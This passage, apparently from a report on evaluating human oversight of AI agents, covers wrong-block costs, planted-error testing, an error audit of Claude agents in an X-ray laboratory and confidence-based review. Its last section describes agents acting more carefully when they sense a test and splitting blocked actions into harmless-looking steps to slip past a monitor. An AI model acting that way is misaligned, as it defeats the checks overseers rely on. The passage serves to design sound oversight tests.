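If a wrong block wastes ten minutes, stopping a dangerous action has to save an average of about 108 hours of work to make up for the wrong blocks. A company might accept this kind of oversight if its agent can delete the customer database, but the oversight would make little sense for an agent that can only misfile documents.

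The person also has to read about 33,000 real actions for each extra catch. That takes about 150 hours at 16 seconds per action, the median time for a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

All these figures depend on only six extra catches. The 95% confidence interval for the extra catch rate is about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the break-even ratio could be between roughly 300 and 1,750, even if the wrong-block rate is exact.

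The correction also assumes that people are as suspicious when danger is rare as when it is common. To check this, the company could give one group a session in which one action in ten is dangerous and another group a much longer session in which one in 100 is. If the two groups have different catch rates or wrong-block rates, the company should not apply the first group's rates to real use.

### How many dangerous actions to plant

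An overseer who stops every planted dangerous action may still miss some real ones. After *n* planted actions without a miss, the overseer's true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, the same limit that applies to Tesla's incident-free miles. If the miss rate is *q*, the chance of stopping all *n* actions is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, assuming they are independent. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

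The company would need about 3,000 dangerous actions without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%. A single miss in *n* dangerous actions raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The rule applies separately to each level of severity. If only 20 of the 200 planted actions would be catastrophic, an overseer who stops all 20 could still have a true miss rate of about one in seven for such actions.

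As with the five photographs in the ear study, variants of one action provide much less evidence about an overseer than the same number of different actions. Hossain and colleagues tested their automatic monitor on 120 violations, made up of five variants of each of 24 attacks, and they warn against treating the variants as independent.

### Who caught what in an X-ray laboratory

Tests with planted errors miss much of what people contribute in real work, such as noticing that a result looks strange. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) audited the errors that arose during actual experiments, in three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. One scientist directed a team of Claude agents. A lead agent coordinated specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement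 and reported the results.

The researchers kept every message. Another Claude model then traced 392 corrected errors to whoever had introduced each one, first pointed it out and fixed it. The totals for the three sessions are:

| | Introduced | Caught | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 (5%) | 57 (15%) | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 (48%) | 176 (45%) | 74 |
| Specialist agents | 145 (37%) | 159 (41%) | 70 |
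| Not attributed to anyone | 36 (9%) | 0 | 89 |

Another 146 errors needed no fix because they were only false statements or beliefs, and the audit found no record of a fix for 12 others. The 89 fixes without a name came in the same message as the correction.

The scientist often caught errors by looking at the results. In the third session, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the scientist noticed on a plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent corrected the program. The scientist made 21 errors, mostly slips such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and agents caught 19 of them.

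Subtracting 21 from 57 doesn't give the scientist's net contribution. The agents might have found some of the 57 errors later themselves, and two of the 57 were the scientist's own. A mistake in a folder name also matters less than a fault that spoils hours of measurements. Most importantly, the audit covers only corrected errors, so it can't show what share of all errors the scientist caught or how many of the scientist's own mistakes nobody noticed.

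The labels are uncertain too. Two OpenAI models checked all 392 accounts of who introduced, caught and fixed an error. One agreed with 84% of them and the other with 79%. A human checker agreed with 18 of 21. The percentages come from one scientist, three sessions and one instrument, so they may not apply to other teams.

The laboratory would need comparable sessions without a scientist to measure what the scientist added. It couldn't just rerun the original sessions without the scientist, because X-ray measurements can change the sample. A company could still audit its own records in the same way to decide which errors to plant in a test. If people mostly catch strange-looking results, a test of only dangerous commands would miss much of their value.

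### How much review a system needs

A company may also want to know how much human review an agent needs to reach a certain level of reliability. Chatrath and colleagues measure this for agents that finish a task and state how confident they are. The company accepts the answers above a chosen level of confidence and sends the rest to a person:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

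One study tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. In the half of the cases used to set the confidence levels, GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 alone 72.5%. To qualify as at least 76% reliable on the other half, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% reviewed. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

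To qualify, a system needed the lower end of the plausible range for its reliability to reach 76%. Another system, GLM-5.2, reached an estimated 76.2% with 10.9% of its answers reviewed, but it didn't qualify because its true reliability could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

Chatrath and colleagues had no people review the answers in this study and instead assumed that an answer would be right 90% of the time after review. With the same share of answers reviewed, Sonnet 5 would still qualify if that figure were 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need at least 81%. The true figure might be well below 90%, because cases in which a system has little confidence are often difficult for people too. A run with real reviewers could measure it.

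The share of answers that need review can also be misleading when a system's confidence scores take only a few values. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. Yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's answers and only 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest available cutoff in Qwen's confidence scores sent far more cases to review than the reliability target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of reliability targets.

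### How a test can mislead

An agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. It would then cause less harm without an overseer than it would in real use, so the overseer would seem less useful. Realistic tasks reduce this risk. If testers plant the dangerous actions instead of waiting for the agent to propose them, the agent's caution will not affect the catch rate, but the agent might still respond unusually when the overseer blocks an action.

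People may also be more alert in a test. The company can look for signs of this by comparing how long staff take over each prompt in the test and at work. If they take 16 seconds in the test and two at work, the measured catch rate is probably too high. With the staff's general consent, the company could also plant an occasional dangerous action in their normal work and make sure the action can't run even if they approve it.

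Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the company can base them on real incidents. Because it knows only about incidents that someone eventually noticed, it should include some that went unnoticed for weeks. It should show overseers only what was visible at the time.

Agents may also adapt to being reviewed. An agent that has just had an action blocked might choose a safer one, or it might break the same action into steps that look harmless. When Hossain and colleagues tried attacks adapted to their monitor, it detected 60 of 80 dangers spread over several steps, down from 69, and runs with a forbidden effect doubled from six to 12 out of 120. A test should therefore let the agent continue after each block and count the harm at the end of the task. The company should repeat all four runs whenever it changes the agent or the reviewer, because a new agent may make different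 mistakes and respond differently to blocks.
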